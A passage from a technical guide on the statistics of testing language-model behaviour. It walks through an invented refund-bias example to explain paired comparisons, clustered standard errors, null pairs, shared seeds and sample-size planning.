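The gap could easily be due to chance by either method. But the test is also poor evidence that the model treats the two customers alike, because the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to each side) runs from −12 to 72 points.

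### Methods for small samples

The two p-values differ because both methods are inaccurate for small samples, in opposite directions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, each with a known true rate. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small tests, intervals for the difference between two rates also contained the true difference far less often than intended. Fisher's exact test is conservative, and its intervals are wider than necessary.

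Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 7 exceptions and 3 refusals, the nurse's rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, one more than each count. The landlord's has parameters 5 and 7. The tester draws a few thousand random values from each distribution, subtracts each landlord value from a nurse value, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. For the refund test, this interval runs from about −13 to 60 points, and the probability that the nurse's rate is higher is 90%.

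That 90% depends on the starting assumption that the two rates are unrelated, even though both come from the same model given nearly identical prompts. A tester who expected similar rates would put the probability lower.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software provides. For 10 exceptions in 10 responses, where the usual formula fails, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

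Miller recommends the bell-curve formula for evaluations with many questions, and Wang considers it adequate above about 100. Bowyer and colleagues want a few hundred, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. The disagreement matters a great deal at ten questions but little at 100, where the formula's error rate is 7.5% instead of 5%.

### What pairing cancels and what it leaves

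Suppose the tester now writes six paraphrases of the refund request. She puts each one into both the nurse prompt and the landlord prompt, and collects 100 responses to every prompt. The invented results are:

| Paraphrase | Nurse | Landlord | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 2 | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| 3 | 35% | 47% | −12 points |
| 4 | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| 5 | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
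| 6 | 40% | 39% | 1 point |
| Average | 59% | 49% | 10 points |

Paraphrase 5 makes the model lenient with both customers. A wording effect that raises both rates by the same number of points doesn't change the difference between them, and any other effect the two prompts share also cancels. For example, in a test with several scenarios, a customer whose headphones arrived broken might get more exceptions whatever his occupation. A judge's general tendency to read replies as exceptions would cancel in the same way.

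Pairing doesn't cancel the sampling noise, because the model draws its responses to the two prompts separately. It also doesn't cancel any effect that differs between the prompts. Under paraphrase 3, the landlord does better than the nurse. That difference is less than two standard errors below zero, so taken alone it could be chance, but the six differences vary far more than sampling noise would explain. A judge who reads sympathy for a nurse as a promise of a refund would also affect only the nurse's side of each pair.

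The variances across the six paraphrases are 396 squared points for the nurse and 183 for the landlord, and the covariance is 175. The variance of the difference is therefore 396 + 183 − 2 × 175 = 229. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the average difference. If the tester had used six paraphrases for the nurse and six unrelated ones for the landlord, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be 9.8 points.

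With W paraphrases and K responses per prompt, the variance of the average difference is:

Var(mean difference) = ( σ²(difference) + σ²(nurse)/K + σ²(landlord)/K ) / W

Here σ²(difference) is the variance of the true difference across paraphrases, and the other two terms are the sampling variances of single responses. Miller derives the same expression for two models that answer the same questions. In the refund test, sampling noise contributes about 44 of the 229 squared points, and true variation between paraphrases contributes the other 185. The true difference therefore has a standard deviation of nearly 14 points around an average of 10, so the size of the favoritism depends heavily on the wording.

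Miller also considers two models whose scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Pairing requires no additional data, and he advises researchers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

### Why pooling the responses overstates certainty

The tester could ignore the paraphrases and treat the data as 600 independent responses for each customer. The table compares this with the two calculations above:

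| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 600 independent responses per customer | 2.9 points | 4 to 16 points |
| Six paired differences | 6.2 points | −6 to 26 points |
| Six unrelated paraphrases per customer | 9.8 points | −12 to 32 points |

The pooled calculation gives a p-value of about 0.05%, apparently overwhelming evidence. The paired calculation gives 17%. (It uses the t-distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 2.57 because six differences give only a rough estimate of their own variance.)

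The pooled standard error is nearly right for a claim about these six texts alone, but it is less than half the correct size for a claim about how the model treats nurses and landlords in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns of the same error in psychology experiments that use language models, where researchers may count repeated responses to one prompt as separate participants.

The same error can occur with models and tasks. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, warns against reporting twelve independent results after running four models on three tasks, since the four runs of each task have much in common. It advises researchers to state which unit they consider independent.

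#### Clustered standard errors

Miller corrects for such groups with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. Applied to differences, the method has four steps:

1. Calculate the difference for each item and subtract the overall average difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
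3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If items in a cluster vary independently, positive and negative deviations partly cancel in step 2, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the items all deviate together, the totals are large and each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller compared the two methods on real results from Anthropic's models:

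| Test | Items in a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

MGSM resembles a behavioral test with paraphrases, because each translation restates the same problem. Ignoring the clusters in MGSM would make the result look almost twice as precise as it is. In a refund test with several scenarios and several paraphrases of each, the scenario is the cluster. If the test has only a few scenarios, the correction isn't enough. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were still too narrow for small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters came close to the intended coverage.

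### How much pairing and averaging gain in practice

In a December 2025 study, Wang measured these effects on more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. Wang separates sampling noise (called "prediction noise" in the study) from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions or, in the refund test, the choice of wordings.

The clearest example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang gives the following standard errors and the smallest differences that would be significant at the 5% level:

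| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging remove different parts of the noise, so using only one leaves much of it. In Wang's theoretical model, the score for one answer has a variance of 0.25 at an average accuracy of 50%. Half of this comes from differences in question difficulty and half from the random draw of the answer. Averaging removes the half from the draw, and pairing removes the half from difficulty if the same questions are hard for both models. Either method alone therefore leaves half of the variance and lowers the standard error only from about 6 points to 4. When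 both are used, the remaining variance comes only from questions that are easier for one model than for the other.

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Wang also used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. Pairing gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

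#### CRUXEval at two temperatures

Temperature changes the balance between the two kinds of noise. On CRUXEval, a test in which models predict what short programs do, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. The total was similar at both temperatures. This fits Miller's example of greedy decoding, where the noise moves from the random draw to the choice of questions.

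#### How far this applies to behavioral tests

Wang found that, with one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. This works because most questions are either easy or hard for a given model, which keeps prediction noise low, so the finding probably doesn't carry over to borderline behavior. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang says other kinds of test still need checking.

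In the refund table, all 12 rates lie between 35% and 86%. With one response per prompt, the variance of a paired difference would be about 0.46, but Wang's rule predicts 0.25. The true standard error would therefore be more than a third larger than predicted. Wang reports a similar exception for multiple-choice tests on which models score little better than guessing.

Wang also warns that averaging can make trivial differences statistically significant. If one model answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%, the difference will be significant with enough samples. The tester should decide separately whether one point would matter to any customer.

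### Which test fits which data

The right significance test depends on what the tester collected:

| Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One matched pair, many responses to each prompt | Fisher's exact test or the Bayesian comparison |
| Many matched pairs, one response to each prompt | McNemar's exact test, also known as the sign test |
| Many matched pairs, several responses to each prompt | Paired t-test or bootstrap over the differences |
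| Several scenarios with paraphrases of each | The same, with scenarios as the independent units |

#### One response to each prompt

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two outcomes differ. Suppose the tester runs 100 scenarios and collects one response to each prompt. In 12 scenarios only the nurse gets an exception, in 2 only the landlord does, and in the other 86 they get the same result. If occupation made no difference, each of the 14 pairs that differ would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 12 to 2 or more unevenly 1.3% of the time, so the 10-point difference is significant.

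*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compares prompt conditions on a fixed set of programming problems, uses an approximate version:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two discordant counts. Wang shows that with many pairs, this kind of test gives the same answer as a bootstrap or a direct calculation of the paired variance. With few pairs, the exact version is safer. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 under another. Four items were rejected only under the second prompt, and one only under the first. The exact p-value is 0.38, and the approximate formula gives 0.18.

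In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 of 20 items under the first prompt and 17 under the second, but its verdict changed on five items.

A one-sided version of the test checks for a change in only one direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses it to check whether compressing a model has reduced its accuracy, where only a decline matters. A tester who would also report favoritism toward landlords needs the two-sided version.

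McNemar's test doesn't suit the original ten responses per customer, because the nurse's first response has no connection to the landlord's first response. Matching the responses in a different order would change the discordant counts.

#### Several responses to each prompt

When each paraphrase has repeated responses, the tester calculates one difference per paraphrase and analyzes those differences. A paired t-test divides their average by its standard error, which gives 10/6.2 = 1.6 for the six refund paraphrases. This is below the threshold of 2.57 for six differences.

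A bootstrap estimates the error by resampling the data. The tester draws six paraphrases at random from her six, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. She does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. Each draw has to keep the nurse and landlord results for a paraphrase together, or she loses the benefit of pairing. She also has to resample whole paraphrases, because resampling single responses would repeat the error of the pooled calculation.

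For the refund table, the bootstrap interval is about −1 to 21 points, and the t-test interval is −6 to 26. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it doesn't allow for how poorly six values represent all possible paraphrases. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations, so the t-test is the better choice for a handful of paraphrases.

#### Many comparisons at once

Comparing ten occupations with each other takes 45 tests, and about two will be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The study of flawed items adjusts its p-values for 40 tests with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which comparisons to include in the correction.

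### Null pairs

A significance test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but not whether occupation caused it. Replacing "nurse" with "landlord" changes both the customer's job and the tokens the model reads. A null pair consists of two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as whether the customer bought blue or gray headphones. Running null pairs through the same test shows how large a difference an irrelevant change in wording can produce.

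The simplest null pair uses the same prompt twice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) applies this idea to repeated training runs and compares it to measuring one object twice to check the ruler's precision. If the model makes an exception half the time and the tester collects ten responses for each copy of the prompt, the two exception rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. The difference between identical prompts reflects sampling noise and changes on the server, and making an irrelevant edit to one prompt adds the effect of wording.

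In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much a null comparison can change a conclusion. They gave 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1 and then swapped the patient's gender in each. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of them, which could look like gender bias. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

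To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. They then reanalyzed an earlier study of how medical models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases did. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six on average.

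#### Flip rates ignore direction

An edit can bias a model's answers even if it flips no more of them than a paraphrase does. Suppose that across 100 scenarios, a paraphrase changes 7 refusals to exceptions and 7 exceptions to refusals. Changing the landlord to a nurse changes 12 refusals to exceptions and 2 exceptions to refusals. Both edits have a flip rate of 14%, but only the change of occupation affects the exception rate, which it raises by 10 points.

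Yang and colleagues address this with a regression that measures the direction of a change. They applied it to a test where models guess people's occupations from short biographies and found a clear gender bias. They also recommend comparing the model's answer probabilities where these are available, since a fall in an answer's probability from 95% to 85% doesn't change the flip rate.

Their main comparison is also stricter than some claims require. It tests whether an edit has a larger effect than a paraphrase, but a model could still treat landlords unfairly if it systematically favored nurses by less than the typical effect of a paraphrase. For the refund test, the tester should therefore compare average signed differences rather than flip rates.

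She could run 19 null pairs, each with the same six paraphrases and the same number of responses as the real pair. If occupation matters no more than the irrelevant edits, each of the 20 average differences is equally likely to be the largest in absolute size, so the real one would be the largest only 5% of the time. This takes 20 times as many responses as the original test. A few null pairs take far fewer and are still enough to reveal a serious problem, such as a blue-and-gray difference as large as the one between nurse and landlord.

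### Sharing a seed between the two prompts

Pairing by paraphrase leaves the sampling noise of both prompts in the difference. In principle, the tester can reduce this noise by using the same random numbers to generate the nurse and landlord responses in each pair.

Suppose a single token decides the refund, and the true exception rates are 70% for the nurse and 40% for the landlord. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and makes an exception if the number is below the customer's rate. With a shared draw of 0.5, the nurse gets an exception and the landlord doesn't. With 0.2 both do, and with 0.9 neither does. The landlord never gets an exception when the nurse doesn't. With separate draws, the difference has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 per pair of responses. Shared draws give the two outcomes a covariance of 0.12, which reduces the variance of the difference to 0.45 − 2 × 0.12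 = 0.21.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by having pairs of models answer the same questions using the same random numbers at each step. On a set of computer science questions, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters this way took 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

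The study compared two models on one prompt, but the same variance formula applies to one model on two prompts, and *FlowCred* (2026) uses it to compare prompts for generating video. The nurse and landlord prompts differ by one word and go to the same model, so their token probabilities should often be close. But once the two replies diverge, the shared random numbers apply to different text, and the correlation between the replies may weaken before the model decides on the refund. The Llama example avoids this problem because each multiple-choice answer was a single letter.

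A small pilot can show whether sharing seeds helps. The tester generates pairs of responses with shared seeds and calculates the correlation between their labels. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, finds that shared seeds reduce variance when this correlation is positive. If there is no correlation, shared seeds perform the same as separate ones. A negative correlation would increase the variance, though it seems unlikely for such similar prompts.

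Shared seeds also pair the responses, so McNemar's test becomes suitable for a single wording. But they wouldn't have made the original result statistically significant. In the most favorable case, the model would give an exception only to the nurse in three of the ten shared draws and only to the landlord in none, and the exact p-value would be 25%.

How often the nurse does better than the landlord depends on whether the two draws in each pair share a seed. With true rates of 70% and 40%, the nurse does better in 42% of separately drawn pairs and the landlord in 12%. With shared seeds, those figures are 30% and 0%. Subtracting the landlord's figure from the nurse's gives 30 points either way, so the tester should report that difference instead of how often the nurse does better.

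Only the two responses in a matched pair should share a seed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable correlation between a model's errors on different questions when every answer had its own seed. When all the questions in one pass used the same seed, their errors became correlated. A random number that tended to select the letter B did so in every question that reached its answer at the same step. Such correlations across paraphrases would keep the sampling noise from averaging out. For six paraphrases with 100 responses each, the tester therefore needs 600 different seeds, each used once for the nurse and once for the landlord.

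## How many samples and paraphrases a test needs

Ten responses to each prompt are too few to compare the nurse and the landlord reliably. If the true exception rates were 70% and 40%, Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. This percentage is the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

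*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, reports simulations of one prompt with five runs under each of two conditions. The power to detect a large effect was only 15% to 23%, depending on the statistical test.

A test with so little power usually finds no significant difference, even when the model treats the two customers differently. The significant results it does produce exaggerate the difference. In this example, the nurse's true lead is 30 percentage points, but with ten responses per prompt, the observed lead must be at least 50 points to be significant.

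### One matched pair

A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences follow a bell curve centered on the true difference d, so 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below d. For 80% of tests to reach significance, d must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

With n responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is √( [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n ), where p1 and p2 are the two true rates. Setting d equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives:

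n = 7.84 × [ p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) ] / d²

For rates of 70% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 responses to each prompt. For 60% and 50%, it is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. The table shows the number of responses per prompt for other cases:

| Lower rate | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference | 30-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 138 | 47 | 24 |
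| 20% | 1,090 | 291 | 79 | 36 |
| 40% | 1,529 | 385 | 95 | 40 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes up to four times as many responses. The number is the same for rates equally far above and below 50%, so distinguishing 80% from 90% takes as many responses as distinguishing 10% from 20%.

The formula assumes a bell curve and slightly underestimates how many responses are needed. A tester who plans to use Fisher's exact test needs about 49 responses per prompt instead of 40 to detect the 30-point difference, and about 408 instead of 385 to detect the 10-point difference.

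A tester with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest difference the test would detect. Miller calls this the minimum detectable effect and recommends calculating it before deciding whether an evaluation is worth running. It is 2.8 times the expected standard error, or about 20 points with 100 responses to each prompt and rates near 50%.

### Several paraphrases of one scenario

All these numbers apply to a claim about one exact pair of prompts. For a claim about the scenario in any reasonable wording, the tester needs several paraphrases, each used in both the nurse prompt and the landlord prompt. As before, W is the number of paraphrases and K the number of responses to each prompt. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference across paraphrases. If both exception rates are close to p, the earlier formula for the variance of the average difference simplifies to:

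Var = τ²/W + 2p(1 − p)/(WK)

The number of paraphrases needed for 80% power is therefore:

W = 7.84 × [ τ² + 2p(1 − p)/K ] / d²

This is Miller's sample-size formula with paraphrases in place of benchmark questions. Suppose that τ is 15 points, p is 0.5, and the tester wants to detect a 10-point difference:

| Responses per prompt (K) | Paraphrases (W) | Total calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 820 |
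| 5 | 97 | 970 |
| 10 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 20 | 38 | 1,520 |
| 50 | 26 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 22 | 4,400 |
| Unlimited | 18 | Unlimited |

Spreading a fixed number of calls over more paraphrases always gives a smaller standard error, unless τ is zero. With 100 responses per customer and the same assumptions, the standard error is 7.8 points for 20 paraphrases with five responses each and 9.7 points for five paraphrases with 20 responses each. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) compares the same two designs on real data from surveys in which language models stand in for the respondents. The design with 20 wordings and five repeats of each had substantially more power for nearly every model.

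The table slightly understates the number of paraphrases needed when W is small, because the tester also has to estimate the standard error from few differences. Adding two paraphrases roughly corrects for this, so the design with 26 paraphrases should have 28.

### Why more samples can't replace paraphrases

The term τ²/W doesn't contain K, so collecting more responses per prompt doesn't reduce it. Even if the tester knew the exact behavior rate for every prompt, she would have only W differences to predict the difference under other wordings. If τ is 15 points and she wants to detect a 10-point difference, she needs at least 18 paraphrases, however many responses she collects.

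Extra samples can help very little, as the invented test with six paraphrases and 100 responses to each prompt shows. Its average difference was 10 points, with a standard error of 6.2. If the true average is also 10 points, a repeat of the test would have about 26% power. Unlimited responses to the same six paraphrases would raise the power only to about 31%.

With two paraphrases, the average difference must exceed 12.7 times its estimated standard error to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided t-test. With only one paraphrase, the tester can't estimate τ, so she can't calculate an error bar for other wordings.

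*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the same limit in a real experiment. The study measured how scores changed over 27 independent series of revisions to a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so the smallest average change the study could detect was about 6.7 points. If repeated runs of one harness varied by about 4 points, unlimited repeats would lower that threshold only to about 5.9. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 126 series, at an estimated cost of $85,000.

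Repeats help more when the random draw causes most of the variation. In the same study, if repeated runs varied by 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change to about 2.1 points. In Wang's example from software problems, the choice of questions added about a sixth as much noise as the random draw. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

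The two parts of the variance are equal when K is 2p(1 − p)/τ². In the refund example, this is 0.5/0.0225, or about 22 responses per prompt. Beyond that point, adding more responses per prompt can reduce the standard error by at most 29%.

### The cheapest number of samples per paraphrase

If new paraphrases took no effort to produce, the best design would collect one response to each prompt. But 410 distinct paraphrases of a short refund request would be hard to write, and people would have to check that each one keeps the rule and the facts the same.

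Let c be the cost of one call, including the judge's label, and let C be the cost of writing and checking one paraphrase. Each paraphrase then costs C + 2Kc, because the tester collects K responses for each of two customers. Multiplying the total cost by the variance removes W:

cost × variance = (C + 2Kc) × (τ² + 2p(1 − p)/K)

When she multiplies this out, one term, 2Kcτ², grows with K, and another, 2p(1 − p)C/K, shrinks. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

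best K = ( √( p(1 − p) ) / τ ) × √( C/c )

Suppose that a checked paraphrase costs $2 and a call costs 2 cents (invented prices). The ratio C/c is 100, so the best K is (0.5/0.15) × 10, or about 33. The total costs for the same 10-point difference are:

| Responses per prompt | Paraphrases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | $836 |
| 10 | 57 | $137 |
| 20 | 38 | $106 |
| 33 | 30 | $100 |
| 50 | 26 | $104 |
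| 100 | 22 | $132 |

The cost changes little between 20 and 50 responses, so rough estimates of τ and the prices are enough. When wording matters more, τ is larger and the best K is smaller. If a model writes and checks the paraphrases for the price of one call each, the best K falls to about 3.

### When to add scenarios

What the tester should multiply depends on how far she wants to generalize:

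| Claim | What the test needs more of |
|---|---|
| The shop's exact prompts treat nurses and landlords differently | Responses |
| The model favors nurses when they ask for a late refund | Paraphrases |
| The model favors nurses when customers ask for exceptions to rules | Scenarios |
| Language models favor nurses | Models, as well as scenarios |

A hundred paraphrases of the late refund can't show how the model would respond to a missed appointment or a lost ticket. The true difference may vary between such scenarios, and a test with only one scenario can't average out that variation. If the standard deviation between scenarios is 10 points, the tester needs at least eight scenarios to detect an average difference of 10 points, however many paraphrases and responses she collects.

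Testing many scenarios takes only slightly more calls than testing many paraphrases of one scenario, because a new scenario with its own wording also counts as a new wording in the three-level variance formula. With ten responses to each prompt, the tester needs either 57 paraphrases of the late refund or 65 scenarios with one wording each. Using the scenarios takes 1,300 calls instead of 1,140 and supports a much broader claim, but it shows little about the late refund. The scenarios also have to be a fair selection of the cases in the claim, and ten versions of a shop refusing a refund are closer to one scenario than to ten.

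Messing compared ways to use the same number of calls on the MMLU knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new prompts. Once no unused questions remained, adding prompts eventually halved the error compared with using a single prompt.

Messing also reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test of AI agents. The published error bars counted only variation between reruns of the same tasks. With those error bars, 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models differed. When he included variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises readers to treat error bars based only on reruns as lower bounds.

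For tests with many scenarios, NIST recommends a mixed model, which is a regression that estimates the variation at every level at once. On three benchmarks and 22 language models, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones.

### Rare behavior

Suppose that the model makes no exception for the landlord in n responses. His true exception rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no exception is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

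(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper 95% bound is about 3/n. After 100 responses without an exception, the exception rate could be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. With ten responses, the approximation gives 30% and the exact equation gives 26%.

The same equation gives the number of responses a tester needs to have a good chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the behavior occurs in 1% of responses, a sample of ten will include it about 10% of the time, a sample of 100 about 63%, and a sample of 300 about 95%.

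The bound applies only to the prompt the tester sampled. If some wordings lead the model to break the rule every time and others never do, a thousand responses to one wording count as a single observation. If ten wordings produce no violation, as many as 26% of all wordings could still produce one, so using many wordings matters even more when searching for rare failures than when estimating an average.

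*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of very rare errors, found that some models failed so rarely on some types of question that its budget was too small to estimate a failure rate. It reports results only for combinations of model and question type with enough observed failures. Showing directly that a model fails less than once in 100,000 responses would take about 300,000 responses without a failure.

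Comparing two rare rates is even harder. Detecting the difference between 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 responses to each prompt. For the same difference in percentage points, the sample-size table shows that rates near zero need fewer responses than rates near one half, but rare behaviors seldom differ by as much as ten points. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* found low power at every budget for models that almost always or almost never answered yes, because their answers for the two products hardly differed.

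Judge errors can also outnumber rare behaviors. Larsen found that the judge gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. Errors at that rate could hide a 1% exception rate, so the tester should read every response that the judge marks as an exception and a random subset of the others.

### Why published advice differs

Recommendations in the literature range from one response per prompt to more than a thousand questions. They differ mostly because they are meant for estimating different quantities.

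Larsen recommends one to ten responses for finding the label that a model gives most often, but three responses per prompt are never enough to compare two prompts. Even the most extreme result, in which the nurse gets three exceptions and the landlord none, has a p-value of 10% under Fisher's exact test.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science task about 100 times to show the whole range of outcomes, including whether the model finishes the task and whether its code runs. With 100 runs of one prompt, the standard error of a behavior rate is at most 5 percentage points. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) also suggests starting with about 100 independent units, but for ranking methods of explaining AI decisions. Random resamples of 100 units from its data recovered the direction of 93.4% of comparisons, and resamples of 300 recovered 96.7%. Some models needed many more units. A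 sample large enough to show which condition scores higher may still give a poor estimate of the size of the difference.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models on a benchmark takes 969 questions under his assumptions, even without any sampling noise. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

| Source | Suggested amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
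| Larsen | 1 to 10 responses per prompt | Find the most common label |
| *One Run Is Not Enough* | About 100 responses per prompt | Describe the range of outcomes |
| *Beyond Proxy Metrics* | About 100 units to start with | Rank several conditions |
| Miller | At least 1,000 questions | Detect a 3-point difference between models |

#### ReliableEval's number of prompts

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a procedure instead of a fixed number. It estimates how many versions of a benchmark's prompts a tester needs to find a model's average score across all equivalent versions:

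1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. Lior and colleagues suggest an error of 1 point with at least 90% confidence.
2. Define which changes keep the meaning the same, such as new instructions, another order of answers, or other separators.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on 100 random versions of the prompts.
4. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n versions and see how far their average scores lie from the average of all 100.
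5. Choose the smallest n for which nearly all subsets are within the acceptable error, then run every model on that many versions.

They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The standard deviation across versions ranged from less than 1 point to about 7, so the required number depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper estimate for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that a cheap model can sometimes replace an expensive one in a pilot.

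The procedure underestimates how many versions a test needs when scores vary a lot, because it draws the subsets from the same 100 versions that serve as the reference. A subset of all 100 matches the reference exactly, whatever the true average is. If scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, a test needs about 190 versions for its average to fall within 1 point of the true average 95% of the time. Comparing subsets with the pool of 100 would give an estimate of only about 65.

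This procedure also runs each version on hundreds or thousands of questions, which averages out much of the sampling noise. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, similarly uses up to ten rewordings for each of 222 questions. Ten rewordings of a single refund request would give a far less precise result.

#### Stopping when the result is precise enough

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering research, also rejects fixed rules such as always running a benchmark 100 times. It recommends starting with a few runs and adding more until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the money runs out.

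A tester has to decide when to stop sampling by the width of the confidence interval. If she instead checks the p-value after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, she will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. She should also set a minimum number of paraphrases, because an early estimate of the standard error can be too small by chance.

### A plan for the refund test

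The invented test with six paraphrases can serve as a pilot. Its estimate of τ was about 14 points, but with only six paraphrases, the true value could be anywhere from about 7 to 37. If the tester plans with 14 and the true value is higher, her test will have too little power. A cautious choice is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, about 21 points here.

A better pilot would have 10 to 15 paraphrases with at least 20 responses to each prompt. With only one response per prompt, the tester couldn't separate τ from sampling noise, which was the problem Romanou and colleagues had with their single runs. The pilot should use the model, settings and judge planned for the main test. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) checked its sample sizes against data from an earlier version of its prompts, and acknowledges that it didn't test whether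 the variance stayed the same after the prompts changed. Messing recommends including several judge models in the pilot if they are available, since judges were often the largest source of variation in his tests.

#### Choosing the numbers

The tester next decides on the smallest difference that would matter. The tester can't get this from the pilot, which gives only a noisy estimate of the actual difference. Suppose the shop would rewrite its instructions only if one group got exceptions at least 10 percentage points more often than another.

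With τ at 21 points and the same prices as before, the best K is (0.5/0.21) × 10, or about 24. The formula for W then gives:

W = 7.84 × (0.0441 + 0.5/24) / 0.01 = 51

Adding two for the t-distribution brings the total to 53 paraphrases. The test takes 2 × 53 × 24 = 2,544 calls and costs about $157, including the paraphrases. Its expected standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval should extend about 7 points on each side of the estimate. If τ is really 14 points, the same test will detect a difference of about 8 points.

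If the shop can't run a test this large, the tester can settle for detecting only larger differences or limit her claim to the shop's exact prompts. If she cuts the paraphrases to six and keeps the broad claim, she will hardly be able to answer the question.

#### Running the calls

The tester divides the calls into 24 rounds. Each round contains one response to each of the 106 prompts, in a new random order. She spreads the rounds over several days, so if the provider changes its servers halfway through, the change affects both customers and all paraphrases about equally. She gives every response its own seed if the service accepts one, unless she is sharing seeds within matched pairs.

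She also runs two null pairs, for example blue against gray headphones and an order number ending in 4 against one ending in 7. Both reuse the same 53 paraphrases, so she writes no new ones. They add 5,088 calls, or about $102. An average difference of 10 points between blue and gray would be nearly three standard errors from zero, and she would have to look for a fault in the test before interpreting the result for nurses.

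#### Fixing the analysis

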